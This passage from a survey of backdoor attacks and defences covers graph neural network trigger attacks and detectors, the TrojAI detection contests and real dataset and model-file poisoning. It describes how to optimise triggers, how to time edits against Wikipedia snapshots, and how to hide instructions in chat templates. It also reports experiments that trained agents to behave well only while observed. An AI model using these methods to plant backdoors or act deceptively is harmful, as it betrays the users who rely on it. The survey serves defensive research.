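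UGBA poisoned 10 nodes in Cora (a small citation graph), 40 in PubMed (a graph of medical papers), 80 in Flickr (a graph of photographs) and 160 in OGB-arxiv. Those 160 nodes were less than 0.1% of all the nodes in OGB-arxiv but about 1% of the labelled examples, because only about a tenth of the nodes had labels.

### DPGBA: triggers that pass for ordinary nodes

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a similarity of 1, although the second is ten times as long. Suppose a network averages the features of a node and its four neighbours, all equal to (3, 4), and an attacker adds a trigger node with features (30, 40) as a fifth neighbour. The trigger then supplies two-thirds of the total. UGBA's generator learned to use such large values, which make a trigger powerful but also conspicuous.

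Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, showed that these triggers are easy to remove. They trained an autoencoder on the poisoned graph and deleted the 3% of nodes that it reconstructed worst. On each of four graphs, this reduced the average success rates of GTA and UGBA from at least 88% to 0%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Their own attack, DPGBA, trains the trigger generator $g$ against a detector $d$ that tries to distinguish trigger nodes from real ones, as in a GAN:

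$$\min_g\max_d\; L_T+\alpha\Big[\sum_{v}\log d(v)+\sum_{t}\log\big(1-d(t)\big)\Big]+\beta L_E$$

Here $v$ stands for real nodes and $t$ for triggers. $L_T$ measures how well the triggers fool a substitute network, with extra weight on nodes that are hard to attack. The detector is given only typical real nodes, because the generator could otherwise satisfy it by imitating the graph's natural outliers, which outlier detection would delete anyway.

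Realistic triggers are harder for a network to learn. $L_E$ compensates by making the network represent poisoned nodes similarly to each other and to nodes of the target class. The table gives each attack's success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets, averaged over three kinds of network. In the two larger graphs, DPGBA poisoned more nodes (160 in Flickr and 565 in OGB-arxiv) than UGBA did.

| Graph | Nodes | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, dissimilar edges cut | DPGBA, no defence | DPGBA, outliers deleted |
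|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 97.0% (83.9%) | 98.9% (82.7%) | 96.7% (83.6%) | 93.9% (83.5%) |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 92.3% (85.1%) | 92.9% (85.1%) | 92.6% (85.1%) | 91.8% (85.1%) |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 97.4% (46.1%) | 90.3% (43.0%) | 96.4% (45.9%) | 94.8% (45.8%) |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 96.6% (64.1%) | 93.1% (62.6%) | 95.1% (65.6%) | 92.4% (65.4%) |

Some of this success would occur without a backdoor. In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) attached DPGBA's triggers to nodes and classified them with a network trained on clean data. The network chose the target class for 34.7% of the nodes in Cora and 5.4% in OGB-arxiv, compared with 14.3% and 2.5% for random guessing. Most of the success therefore comes from the planted association, especially in OGB-arxiv, the larger graph.

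### Triggers without new nodes

Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, tested SPEAR, a recent attack that leaves every edge intact and changes only the victim node's features. It alters about 2% of the features, or five features if that is more. Without a defence, SPEAR's success rate was between 92.8% and 100% on the four graphs. Cutting edges between dissimilar nodes left the rate at 95% or higher, and deleting outliers left it between 73% and 99%.

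Someone who wants their own account misclassified could edit its profile, which is even easier than creating fake friends. Planting the backdoor is harder because the attacker must also control the features of some training nodes, perhaps by registering those accounts themselves.

### Triggers that carry across training methods

UGBA and DPGBA assume that the victim trains the network on labelled examples. Labels are expensive, so many developers use other methods. In contrastive learning, a network learns to describe nodes without labels, by matching altered versions of the same graph. In prompt-based learning, the developer keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains a small addition to its input for each new task.

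In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, Liu and Li (2025) showed that older triggers succeed much less often against a prompt-based network than against one trained on labels. On PubMed, the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA fell from about 88% to 93% to between 20% and 38%.

The CP-GBA attack starts with real pieces of the graph around nodes of the target class. It groups them into clusters, keeps a representative piece from each, and adjusts these pieces to fool a prompt-based substitute model. The adjusted pieces serve as triggers, and to attack a node, CP-GBA attaches the trigger most similar to it. Averaged over all three training methods, its success rate was 92% to 96% on four graphs, compared with 63% to 73% for the best older attack on each graph.

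When Liu and Li adjusted the triggers against an ordinary supervised network instead, the attack still succeeded 78.5% to 86.9% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from starting with realistic pieces. Such triggers might also cause a clean network to misclassify nodes, because they resemble real evidence for the target class.

### E-SAGE: cutting the edges that explain too much

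A trigger has to change the prediction for its victim, so the edge that attaches it should matter unusually much. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, use this to clean each node's surroundings just before the network classifies it. They measure importance with integrated gradients. If $a$ is the list of edges, with a 1 for each, the importance of edge $e$ to the output $F$ is

$$I(e)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_e}\,d\alpha$$

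In other words, the method gradually increases the weights of all the edges together and adds up the effect of $e$ along the way. If the most important edge scores above a threshold, E-SAGE removes it and repeats the calculation, because one strong trigger edge can make others look unimportant. The threshold is about 0.78 for a node with one neighbour and 0.45 for a node with ten, since losing a genuine edge does more harm to a node with few edges.

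E-SAGE reduced UGBA's success rate from 80.1% to 6.1% on Cora, from 93.2% to 6.4% on PubMed and from 97.6% to 0.07% on Flickr. In clean networks, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 77.7% on Cora but not on the other two graphs.

Yuan and colleagues also modified UGBA to attach two or three triggers to the same node, and E-SAGE still lowered the attack's success rate. However, E-SAGE cuts only about a quarter of a node's edges. If a node has four real neighbours and three triggers, it removes at most two edges, so at least one trigger remains. They did not test DPGBA or an attacker who trains triggers to have low importance scores.

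### RIGBD: removing edges at random

Zhang, Lin and colleagues' defence, RIGBD, uses the same dependence to find poisoned training nodes. It trains a network on the poisoned graph, then removes each edge with probability 0.5 and checks how much the predictions change. It does this 20 times and gives each node $i$ the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\,p_i^{(k)}\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the original prediction, $p_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction in round $k$, and KL measures how much the two differ. An ordinary node has several neighbours that point to the same answer, so losing half of them should change little. A poisoned node's prediction changes sharply when it loses the trigger.

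If a single edge attaches the trigger, the chance that the edge remains in all 20 rounds is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. If two edges attach it, both must be removed in the same round to detach it, and the chance that this never happens is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. A defender who removed one edge at a time would always leave a two-edge trigger attached.

RIGBD takes the label of the highest-scoring node as the target class. It then trains a new network to have low confidence in that label on the suspicious nodes, so that triggers don't influence its predictions. This works far better than deleting the nodes. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used weak detection settings that found only 17.4% of the poisoned nodes. Training this way on those nodes reduced DPGBA's success rate to 1.86%, whereas deleting them left it at about 80%.

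With the normal settings, RIGBD cut the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to 0.34% or less on six graphs. Clean accuracy was at most about 1.1 points below that of an undefended network. All three attacks predate RIGBD, and later attacks have beaten it. SPEAR, which has no trigger edge to remove, succeeded 62.3% to 100% of the time, and CP-GBA 88% to 91%.

### PRAETORIAN: two ways to be influential

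An attacker might try to evade RIGBD by spreading a trigger's influence over several nodes. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a trigger can get enough influence only from a few powerful nodes or from the combined effect of several nodes. Their defence, PRAETORIAN, looks for both sources of influence.

To find powerful nodes, PRAETORIAN hides one node's features at a time and measures how much the predictions for that node's neighbours change. To find groups, it trains an autoencoder to predict a node's hidden features from the surrounding nodes. Trigger nodes that follow a shared pattern are unusually easy to predict. The outlier detector that defeated UGBA instead flagged nodes that were unusually hard to reconstruct, and DPGBA was trained to avoid producing such nodes. PRAETORIAN combines the two scores, removes the suspicious nodes, and trains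 the network against the target label much as RIGBD does.

The defence needs both scores. In OGB-arxiv, GTA still succeeded 96.0% of the time when the defence looked only for groups, and DPGBA succeeded 92.7% of the time when the defence looked only for powerful nodes. With both scores, the average success rate of four attacks across four graphs was 0.55%, and average clean accuracy was 0.62 points lower than for networks trained on clean graphs. The gap in accuracy was much larger in Cora after GTA, where the defended network scored 76.9% and a clean one scored 83.6%. The undefended network scored only 75.9%, so the attack may have caused most of that loss.

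PRAETORIAN has been tested against more adaptive attacks than the other defences here, though its designers wrote them all. Among the attacks that left clean accuracy almost unchanged, the most successful used a single trigger node, so there was no group to find. It attached this node only to nodes already in the target class, so the trigger had little visible influence. On Cora, with ten poisoned nodes, a version based on DPGBA succeeded 53.7% of the time without the defence and 18.1% with it. PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the poisoned nodes. Poisoning 80 nodes made them easier to find, and the attack then failed completely.

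Another attack added random noise to the triggers and poisoned many nodes. It could succeed more than 80% of the time, but only by reducing clean accuracy by at least 10 points, which a customer would probably notice. The success rate was at most 2.2% for attacks that had full knowledge of the defence, used weak triggers in training and strong ones later, or used several target labels. All of these attacks attach new nodes, so these results don't show how PRAETORIAN would handle SPEAR.

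### CoGBD: nodes that don't match their surroundings

Pan and Chen designed CoGBD to handle both kinds of trigger. It relies on what they call feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

$$H(v)=\cos\big(x_v,\ \mathrm{combine}\{x_u:u\in N(v)\}\big)$$

In OGB-arxiv, clean nodes average more than 0.8, while victims average 0.09 under SPEAR and 0.53 under DPGBA. The difference is sometimes tiny, however. UGBA's trigger nodes average 0.80 in OGB-arxiv, and SPEAR's victims in Flickr average 0.31, compared with 0.32 for clean nodes.

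CoGBD therefore trains an autoencoder to rebuild both a node's own features and those of its neighbourhood. For each node, it adds the errors in rebuilding each and the mismatch between them. It treats the 3% of nodes with the largest totals as suspicious, even in an unpoisoned graph. To limit the damage from false alarms, it weights each node in training according to its error.

GTA, UGBA and DPGBA succeeded at most 2.9% of the time against CoGBD, and SPEAR at most 7.3%. Clean accuracy was never more than 1 point below that of an undefended network. These results depend on the weights of the three errors, and a defender has to choose those weights without knowing the attack. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA's success rate rose from 0.06% to 79.3% when Pan and Chen left out the mismatch term.

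The CoGBD paper also includes a theorem that any effective attack lowers the average homophily of the poisoned nodes below that of clean ones. An attacker may be able to get round this by choosing victims that match their neighbours unusually well, so that they still look normal after a small drop. The four attacks in the main tests all existed before CoGBD, so none was designed to choose victims this way.

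### Why the published results disagree

Three teams tested RIGBD against the same attacks. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded.

| Attack and graph | RIGBD's designers | CoGBD's designers | PRAETORIAN's designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0.00% | 94.6% |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.00% | 0.02% | 61.5% |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 0.00% | 9.8% | 85.7% |
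| UGBA, PubMed | 0.01% | 11.8% | 95.5% |

PRAETORIAN's designers poisoned only 40 nodes in PubMed, while the other two teams poisoned 160, so RIGBD had fewer examples to learn from in PRAETORIAN's tests. But all three teams poisoned the same number of nodes in OGB-arxiv and in Flickr. RIGBD infers the target class from one node, so a single misleading node could make it train against the wrong label. That might explain why it sometimes works perfectly and sometimes hardly at all.

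Results for the simpler defences vary as much. Cutting dissimilar edges in OGB-arxiv left DPGBA with a success rate of 90.5% in RIGBD's tests and 0.16% in CoGBD's. PRAETORIAN's tests also put outlier deletion at a disadvantage by applying it only during training, although it can run during use as well. Each team reports that its own defence does best, so the near-zero figures for PRAETORIAN and CoGBD need outside testing, as RIGBD has had.

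### How realistic the setting is

The graphs are public benchmarks, and the largest has fewer than 170,000 nodes. In Flickr, which has seven classes, even a clean network classifies fewer than half of the photographs correctly. Most of the other graphs are citation networks, where the threat is somewhat artificial. Someone could publish a fake paper that cites a real one, but would find it harder to change the real paper's subject label in the training data. Fraud detection and social networks are more plausible targets, especially where labels come from users' reports.

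The attacks also insert trigger features directly as numbers. In OGB-arxiv, each node is a paper, described by 128 numbers averaged over the words in its title and abstract. A real attacker would have to write a title and abstract that produce the numbers the generator chose. Xi and colleagues checked that their altered Android apps still ran, but the tests of UGBA and DPGBA include no comparable check.

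Some defenders also get the advantage of access to the training data. RIGBD, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD all need the poisoned training graph and retrain the network. A customer who downloads a finished model without its training data would instead have to clean the graph while using the model, by applying E-SAGE, cutting edges between dissimilar nodes or deleting outliers. The SPEAR attack largely withstood the two simpler methods, and it adds no edges for E-SAGE to cut.

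## Blind detection contests

Each of the three teams that tested RIGBD chose its own settings and recommended its own defence. A blind contest removes most of those choices. The organisers decide which models get backdoors, and the designers can't tune their detectors to match the answers because they don't know them.

The largest such contest is TrojAI. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, launched the programme in 2019 as a two-year effort and then extended it, according to the agency's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers eventually trained 19,264 models for it, about half of them with backdoors.

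### How TrojAI hid the answers

In each round, the organisers published models labelled as clean or backdoored for training detectors, and kept a test set and a holdout set secret. Teams sent their detectors to NIST as self-contained programs. NIST ran them on machines cut off from the internet and returned scores and error logs. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours and might have learned something about the test set by trial and error, so the organisers kept the holdout set to detect this.

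Contestants did not know which of the hidden models had backdoors, but they had labelled models built in the same way, so they could learn what kind of backdoor to look for. A customer with one suspect model has no such collection. The organisers provided fewer labelled models over time, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored.

The main score was initially cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better. A detector that always assigns 50% scores 0.69, while a single confident mistake with $p=0.01$ scores 4.6. Teams spent a lot of effort adjusting their detectors' confidence, so the organisers switched to AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one.

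### Lava, coloured walls and a vehicle with followers

Four rounds used reinforcement learning agents. The first was set in LavaWorld, the lava grid described earlier. The trigger multiplied every number in the agent's observation by one constant and added another, which made the agent head for the lava. With constants of 2 and 1, for example, a square coded as 3 would become 7.

The second round had randomly placed lava and the same kind of trigger that Ashcraft and Karra used, in this case a cross of five lava squares.

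In the third round, the agent saw an object in a room, walked down a corridor to a junction, and had to turn towards the matching object. Every wall square had a random colour, and a particular pattern of colours was the trigger. The agent couldn't see the pattern from where it finished, so it had to remember both the object and the pattern.

In the fourth round, a simulated vehicle used lidar to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle, while other objects wandered around it. When these objects flanked the vehicle or followed close behind it, they triggered the backdoor, and the vehicle drove at the obstacle. As in BackdooRL, the attacker only has to move in the victim's view.

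The table gives the average results for the three rounds that Reese and colleagues analysed in this way.

| Round | Hidden agents | Detectors averaged | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lava | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Coloured walls | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Vehicle | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These averages cover only detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5, an AUC of at least 0.85, and results for more than half of the models. They therefore couldn't be below 0.85, and they don't describe a typical submission. Each qualifying version of a detector counts separately, so some teams count several times.

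Still, the best detectors were very good, with at least one team reaching 0.999 in each of the random lava and vehicle rounds. But individual agents could be much harder to classify than the averages suggest. In the memory round, 12 of the 17 detectors misclassified an agent that had its own colour pattern.

### Reading the weights or searching for the trigger

TrojAI's teams mostly used two methods. Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights without running it on any input. One version examines the last layer of an image classifier. If a trigger can turn any picture into the target class, that class has to accept an unusually wide range of internal activity, so its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. Suppose that the sums for five classes are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 23. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the whole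 range:

$$Q = \frac{23-13}{23-10} \approx 0.77$$

For five values, a $Q$ above 0.71 would be rare by chance, so the last class looks suspicious.

Other methods train a classifier on the weights of the labelled models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tests a linear classifier on models from TrojAI and another contest. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so this method sorts the weights before comparing models.

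Trigger inversion gives more direct evidence because it produces an input that anyone can try, but it takes far more computing. In one object detection round, a detector had 10 minutes per model, while older scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours. A team from Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by starting with many possible targets and quickly dropping the unpromising ones. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful method overall, especially for larger models, while weight analysis does best on small models when there are other models to compare them with.

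A team from SRI International developed one of the best methods for agents. It measured how each number in an ordinary observation affected the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward. Lava ahead made clean agents less likely to move forward, but it didn't have this effect on backdoored agents, presumably because training had sometimes rewarded them for entering lava. A classifier trained on these measurements reached an AUC of 0.99 in the first LavaWorld round and 0.98 in the random lava round without any tuning. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one trigger, but the harmful behaviour in both rounds was walking into lava.

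### Why language models were harder

In April 2024, two teams scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 on 12 hidden language models. If six of the 12 had backdoors, random guessing would rank them perfectly only once in 924 tries on average, so luck is unlikely to explain the scores. In an October 2024 round with 136 hidden language models, every submitted detector scored an AUC below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor.

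The earlier backdoors were easy to find because their triggers and responses had fixed wording. A model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words when given the first. The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, searched for the response instead of the trigger. It tried possible first words of a response after ordinary prompts and checked whether the model then continued with near certainty, as it would if it had memorised one exact sentence.

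The organisers then moved to backdoors that change the meaning of an answer, such as one that adds an advertisement suited to the question. Such a model has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find, which probably explains much of the collapse. Teams had 12 labelled models in April and 11 in October, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain it.

Small size probably does not fully explain why agents were easier. Some of TrojAI's agents did have only a few small layers, whereas its language models had up to 9 billion parameters, among which a backdoor's traces can disappear. Teams also had 222 labelled agents to learn from in the random lava round. But detectors had great trouble with other small models. One round used networks that identify which packing tool produced a malicious Windows program. Their files averaged 3.4 megabytes, compared with 69 for the random lava agents, and teams had 120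 labelled examples. No detector passed the usual quality threshold. After the analysts lowered it, five qualified, with a mean AUC of 0.721.

So size can't be the whole explanation. The agents' backdoors also reversed the goal of the task, which is a large change in behaviour. A backdoor that made the vehicle take a slightly longer route might have been much harder to detect.

### Detectors that learned the wrong lesson

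A detector can memorise the labelled models much as a classifier can memorise its training pictures. In the fourth image classification round, one team submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the labelled models and badly on the hidden ones. Its next version did worse on the labelled models but well enough on the hidden ones to meet the round's target. The teams examined don't seem to have gained much by probing the test set with repeated submissions, since their test scores weren't much better than their holdout scores.

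The analysts also ran detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's detector did well in the third round, for which it was built, but poorly on models from the second and fourth. Another team's later detectors did better on models from older rounds, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of backdoor. Moving from images to text was harder still, and teams had to do substantial new work for each domain even when they kept the same basic method. A high score in one round is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would do on a different kind of model.

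### Removing a backdoor after detection

TrojAI also ran rounds in which teams tried to repair models. For a backdoored model, the score was

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $S$ is the attack success rate and $A$ is the clean performance. A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores $0.8\times0.9=0.72$.

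SRI International cut attack success on image classifiers to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. Its method corrects the network's internal activity for each input, so the backdoor stays in the weights.

Results on language models were much worse. The entry with the highest fidelity, 0.52, still left an average attack success rate of 66%. The entry that reduced attack success the most, to 41%, also reduced the models' score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from about 59% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

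Even the best entry's score of 0.52 overstates how well it worked. The first factor counts as 1 for clean models, so a program that changed nothing would score 1 on every clean model and 0 on every backdoored one. Because nearly half the models were clean, it would average between 0.4 and 0.5.

### False alarms and natural trojans

Reese and colleagues identified the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and there were hardly any in the other three.

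They called these models candidates for natural vulnerabilities, since a detector might be reacting to a real flaw. In one round with models that classify reviews as favourable or not, 36 of the 252 clean models were candidates. Half of the 36 were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. Candidates also tended to have had more adversarial training against slightly altered inputs. Neither pattern held in every round, and a false alarm doesn't prove that a model has a flaw an attacker could use.

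The Purdue team's work gives stronger evidence. In clean object detection models, the team found patches that succeeded more than 50% of the time. Like the cyclic attack on Go programs, these patches exploit real weaknesses that nobody planted. When the team searched for planted triggers, it often recovered only rough versions that worked 50% to 70% of the time. A detector that relied on the success rate alone would therefore confuse the patches found in clean models with planted triggers.

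The team's Ex-Ray method tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a patch makes a classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons that normally distinguishes the two signs, meaning that swapping their activity between pictures also swaps the labels. If the patch works mainly through those neurons, it probably imitates a real feature of speed-limit signs, so Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check to one existing scanner raised its accuracy by 17% to 41%. An attacker who knew about the check could try to plant a trigger that works through the same neurons.

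### An attempt to grow a treacherous agent

Besides natural trojans, TrojAI's organisers looked for something more like deliberate concealment, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible behaves well only while people can still switch it off.

The organisers built simple environments in which a signal or another agent served as the observer, and set the rewards so that an agent would gain by behaving well only while observed. Agents trained in the ordinary way did not develop this behaviour, a treacherous turn, but the organisers easily produced it by poisoning the training or having the agent imitate examples.

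This is only weak evidence that such behaviour won't arise by itself. An agent learning by trial and error has to perform the profitable sequence by chance before training can reinforce it, and these agents may never have done so. The experiment does show that knowing a network can carry a behaviour is little help in judging how likely ordinary training is to produce it.

### Contests outside TrojAI

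The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 used image classifiers. According to *DeBackdoor* (2025), it drew 39 submissions, and the best one trained a classifier on the weights of 1,000 labelled models. The method in *DeBackdoor* beat every submission with much less information, but its designers ran that comparison themselves after the contest. It did less well on handwritten digits, where planted patches could be as large as 10 by 10 pixels, about an eighth of the picture. A patch that size can fool a clean network too.

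Contestants in the 2023 edition were given a language model and a list of target outputs, and had to find the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the top teams achieved a recall of only about 0.16, roughly what they could have got by sampling random sentences similar to the example triggers. Finding other prompts that produced the targets was far easier. Such prompts may be enough to show that a model can misbehave, but they don't reveal what the attacker planted.

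In the Rayan AI Contest, detectors received only the suspect model and 1% of its clean training data, with no information about the type of attack. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a winning entry that substantially improved a published method that was about 60% accurate. The European Space Agency ran a contest from May to August 2025 on 45 models that forecast several measurements over time. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), contestants had to reconstruct each trigger, knowing its size and that the backdoored model would repeat the trigger's pattern in its forecast.

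None of these contests or TrojAI's rounds covered image generators or graph neural networks. Nobody appears to have run a comparable contest for either.

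## Evidence from models and data in public use

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors described so far, mostly in models' weights. Evidence about real attackers comes mainly from security companies and independent researchers who inspect public models and datasets, and who use the word "backdoor" loosely. A model file can contain ordinary malicious code, which attacks the computer of anyone who opens the file and has nothing to do with what the model has learned. An attacker can also poison training data, which may or may not plant a backdoor in the models trained on it. For example, a report by the security company JFrog, cited in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), has "silent backdoors" in its title but is about malicious code in model files.

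### Malicious code in model files

Most of the confirmed attacks on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, involve malicious code. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's model for removing personal information from text. Users who followed its instructions ran a script that downloaded a program for stealing data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated the figure. Investigators then found six more repositories with a similar script.

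In the same month, an automated scan of new uploads led Ali (2026) to an adapter, a small set of extra weights for an existing model. *Malicious ML Model Report* describes how the adapter's files ran commands as soon as someone loaded them, collected information about the computer and contacted outside servers. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports on other models that opened a "reverse shell", a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the victim's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws that also exposed users of image generators. The flaws, fixed in May 2026, let a specially made repository run code on the computer of someone loading a diffusion model.

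None of these attacks depends on the values of the model's weights. A malicious dataset may also have nothing to do with training. The security company Bitdefender found Android malware uploaded to Hugging Face as datasets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware*. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems through a dataset that exploited flaws in the software that processes uploads. An intruder in those systems might have been able to replace the weights of popular models, but SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets.

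### Buying part of a dataset

Many image datasets are too large to distribute, or copyright prevents it, so their maintainers publish only a list of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images. But domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can put different images at the same addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that for at most $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets they examined. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

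The table shows five of the datasets. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
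| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Someone who buys a domain can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches images with text. The model misclassified a particular image as they intended in 60% of attempts. In a similar test, they made a model label a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Each attack targeted one image and had no reusable trigger, but an attacker could use the same domains to try to plant a backdoor.

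Wikipedia is harder to poison because its editors usually undo vandalism quickly. However, many developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, and the software that makes them copies the articles in a fixed order. If $t_0$ is when a snapshot starts and $t_i$ is when it reaches article $i$, an attacker can estimate

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

from the times of the previous snapshot. If the last snapshot reached an article five hours after it started, the next one probably will too, and the attacker can edit the article just before then. Even if an editor reverses the change minutes later, the snapshot keeps it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 6.5% of such edits would get into the English snapshot if Wikipedia did nothing else to stop them. They recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors have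 had time to correct it.

They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the domain attack. In CC3M, only one domain had changed hands and started to serve different images, and its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed since the dataset's release, and a check of a few thousand domains found nothing malicious. The search compared summaries of the images' content, so it could have missed images altered too subtly to affect those summaries.

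Six of the ten datasets have since added a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the original file. The downloading software computes the hash of the file it receives and discards the image if the two hashes differ. Carlini and colleagues added this check as an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. The check stops the attack but also discards harmless images, because resizing an image changes its hash. Of the 2.9 million CC3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

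### Nightshade

Some people poison training data openly. Nightshade is a free program that artists can use to alter their pictures before posting them, so that a company that trains on them without permission damages its own model. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, explain how it works. To attack the word "dog", the program starts with an ordinary photograph of a dog, $x$, and a generated picture of a cat, $x_{\text{cat}}$. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

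$$\min_\delta\ \lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x_{\text{cat}})\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert<p$$

where $F$ is the part of an image generator that turns a picture into numbers, and $p$ limits the visible change. To a person the result still looks like a dog, and its caption still says "dog", but a generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to draw cats when asked for dogs.

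A few such pictures can corrupt a generator's output for a word because even common words appear in a small share of its training data, about 0.1% for "dog". In laboratory tests on four generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, 50 altered pictures made 70% to 80% of the outputs for the chosen word wrong, and 200 made more than 84% wrong. The damage also spread to related words such as "puppy". Attacking 250 words with 100 pictures each raised Stable Diffusion XL's FID from 15.0 to 39.6, a worse score than that of a GAN from 2017.

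These tests make the attack look easier than it would be against a model trained from scratch on billions of pictures. For three of the generators, the researchers further trained a finished model on only 100,000 new pictures. When they trained the fourth from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the word, at about 2% of them. The finished models had originally been trained on an average of 986,000 related pictures per word, so if the 2% held at that scale, an attack on their original training would need about 20,000 altered pictures per word. The 250 documents that were enough to poison language models of very different sizes are therefore a poor guide to how many altered pictures an attack on an image generator would need.

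People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style, had almost nine million downloads between them, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). But downloads don't show how many altered pictures are online or in training data. No published study appears to show that Nightshade has damaged a generator in public use. Companies can also clean the pictures before training on them. Researchers at Cambridge and two other universities built LightShed, which detects and removes Nightshade's changes.

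Nightshade poisons training data but does not plant a backdoor, because it has no secret trigger. Anyone who asks the poisoned model for a dog gets the wrong animal, and the model's developer could notice this in routine testing.

### Triggers in chat templates

The closest known cases to a real backdoor attack involve chat templates, short scripts that format each conversation before the model reads it. People who run language models on their own computers often download them as GGUF files, which contain both the weights and a template. An attacker can add hidden instructions to the template, including ones that apply only if the user types certain words. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that this requires no retraining.

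Pillar Security (2025) described the technique in July 2025 and reported it to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models. Neither treated it as a flaw in its platform. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports a later test in which several models with malicious templates were uploaded to Hugging Face. The site's security scan of one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, finished without a warning.

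In November 2026, an independent researcher found attackers using the method. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. They belonged to two accounts:

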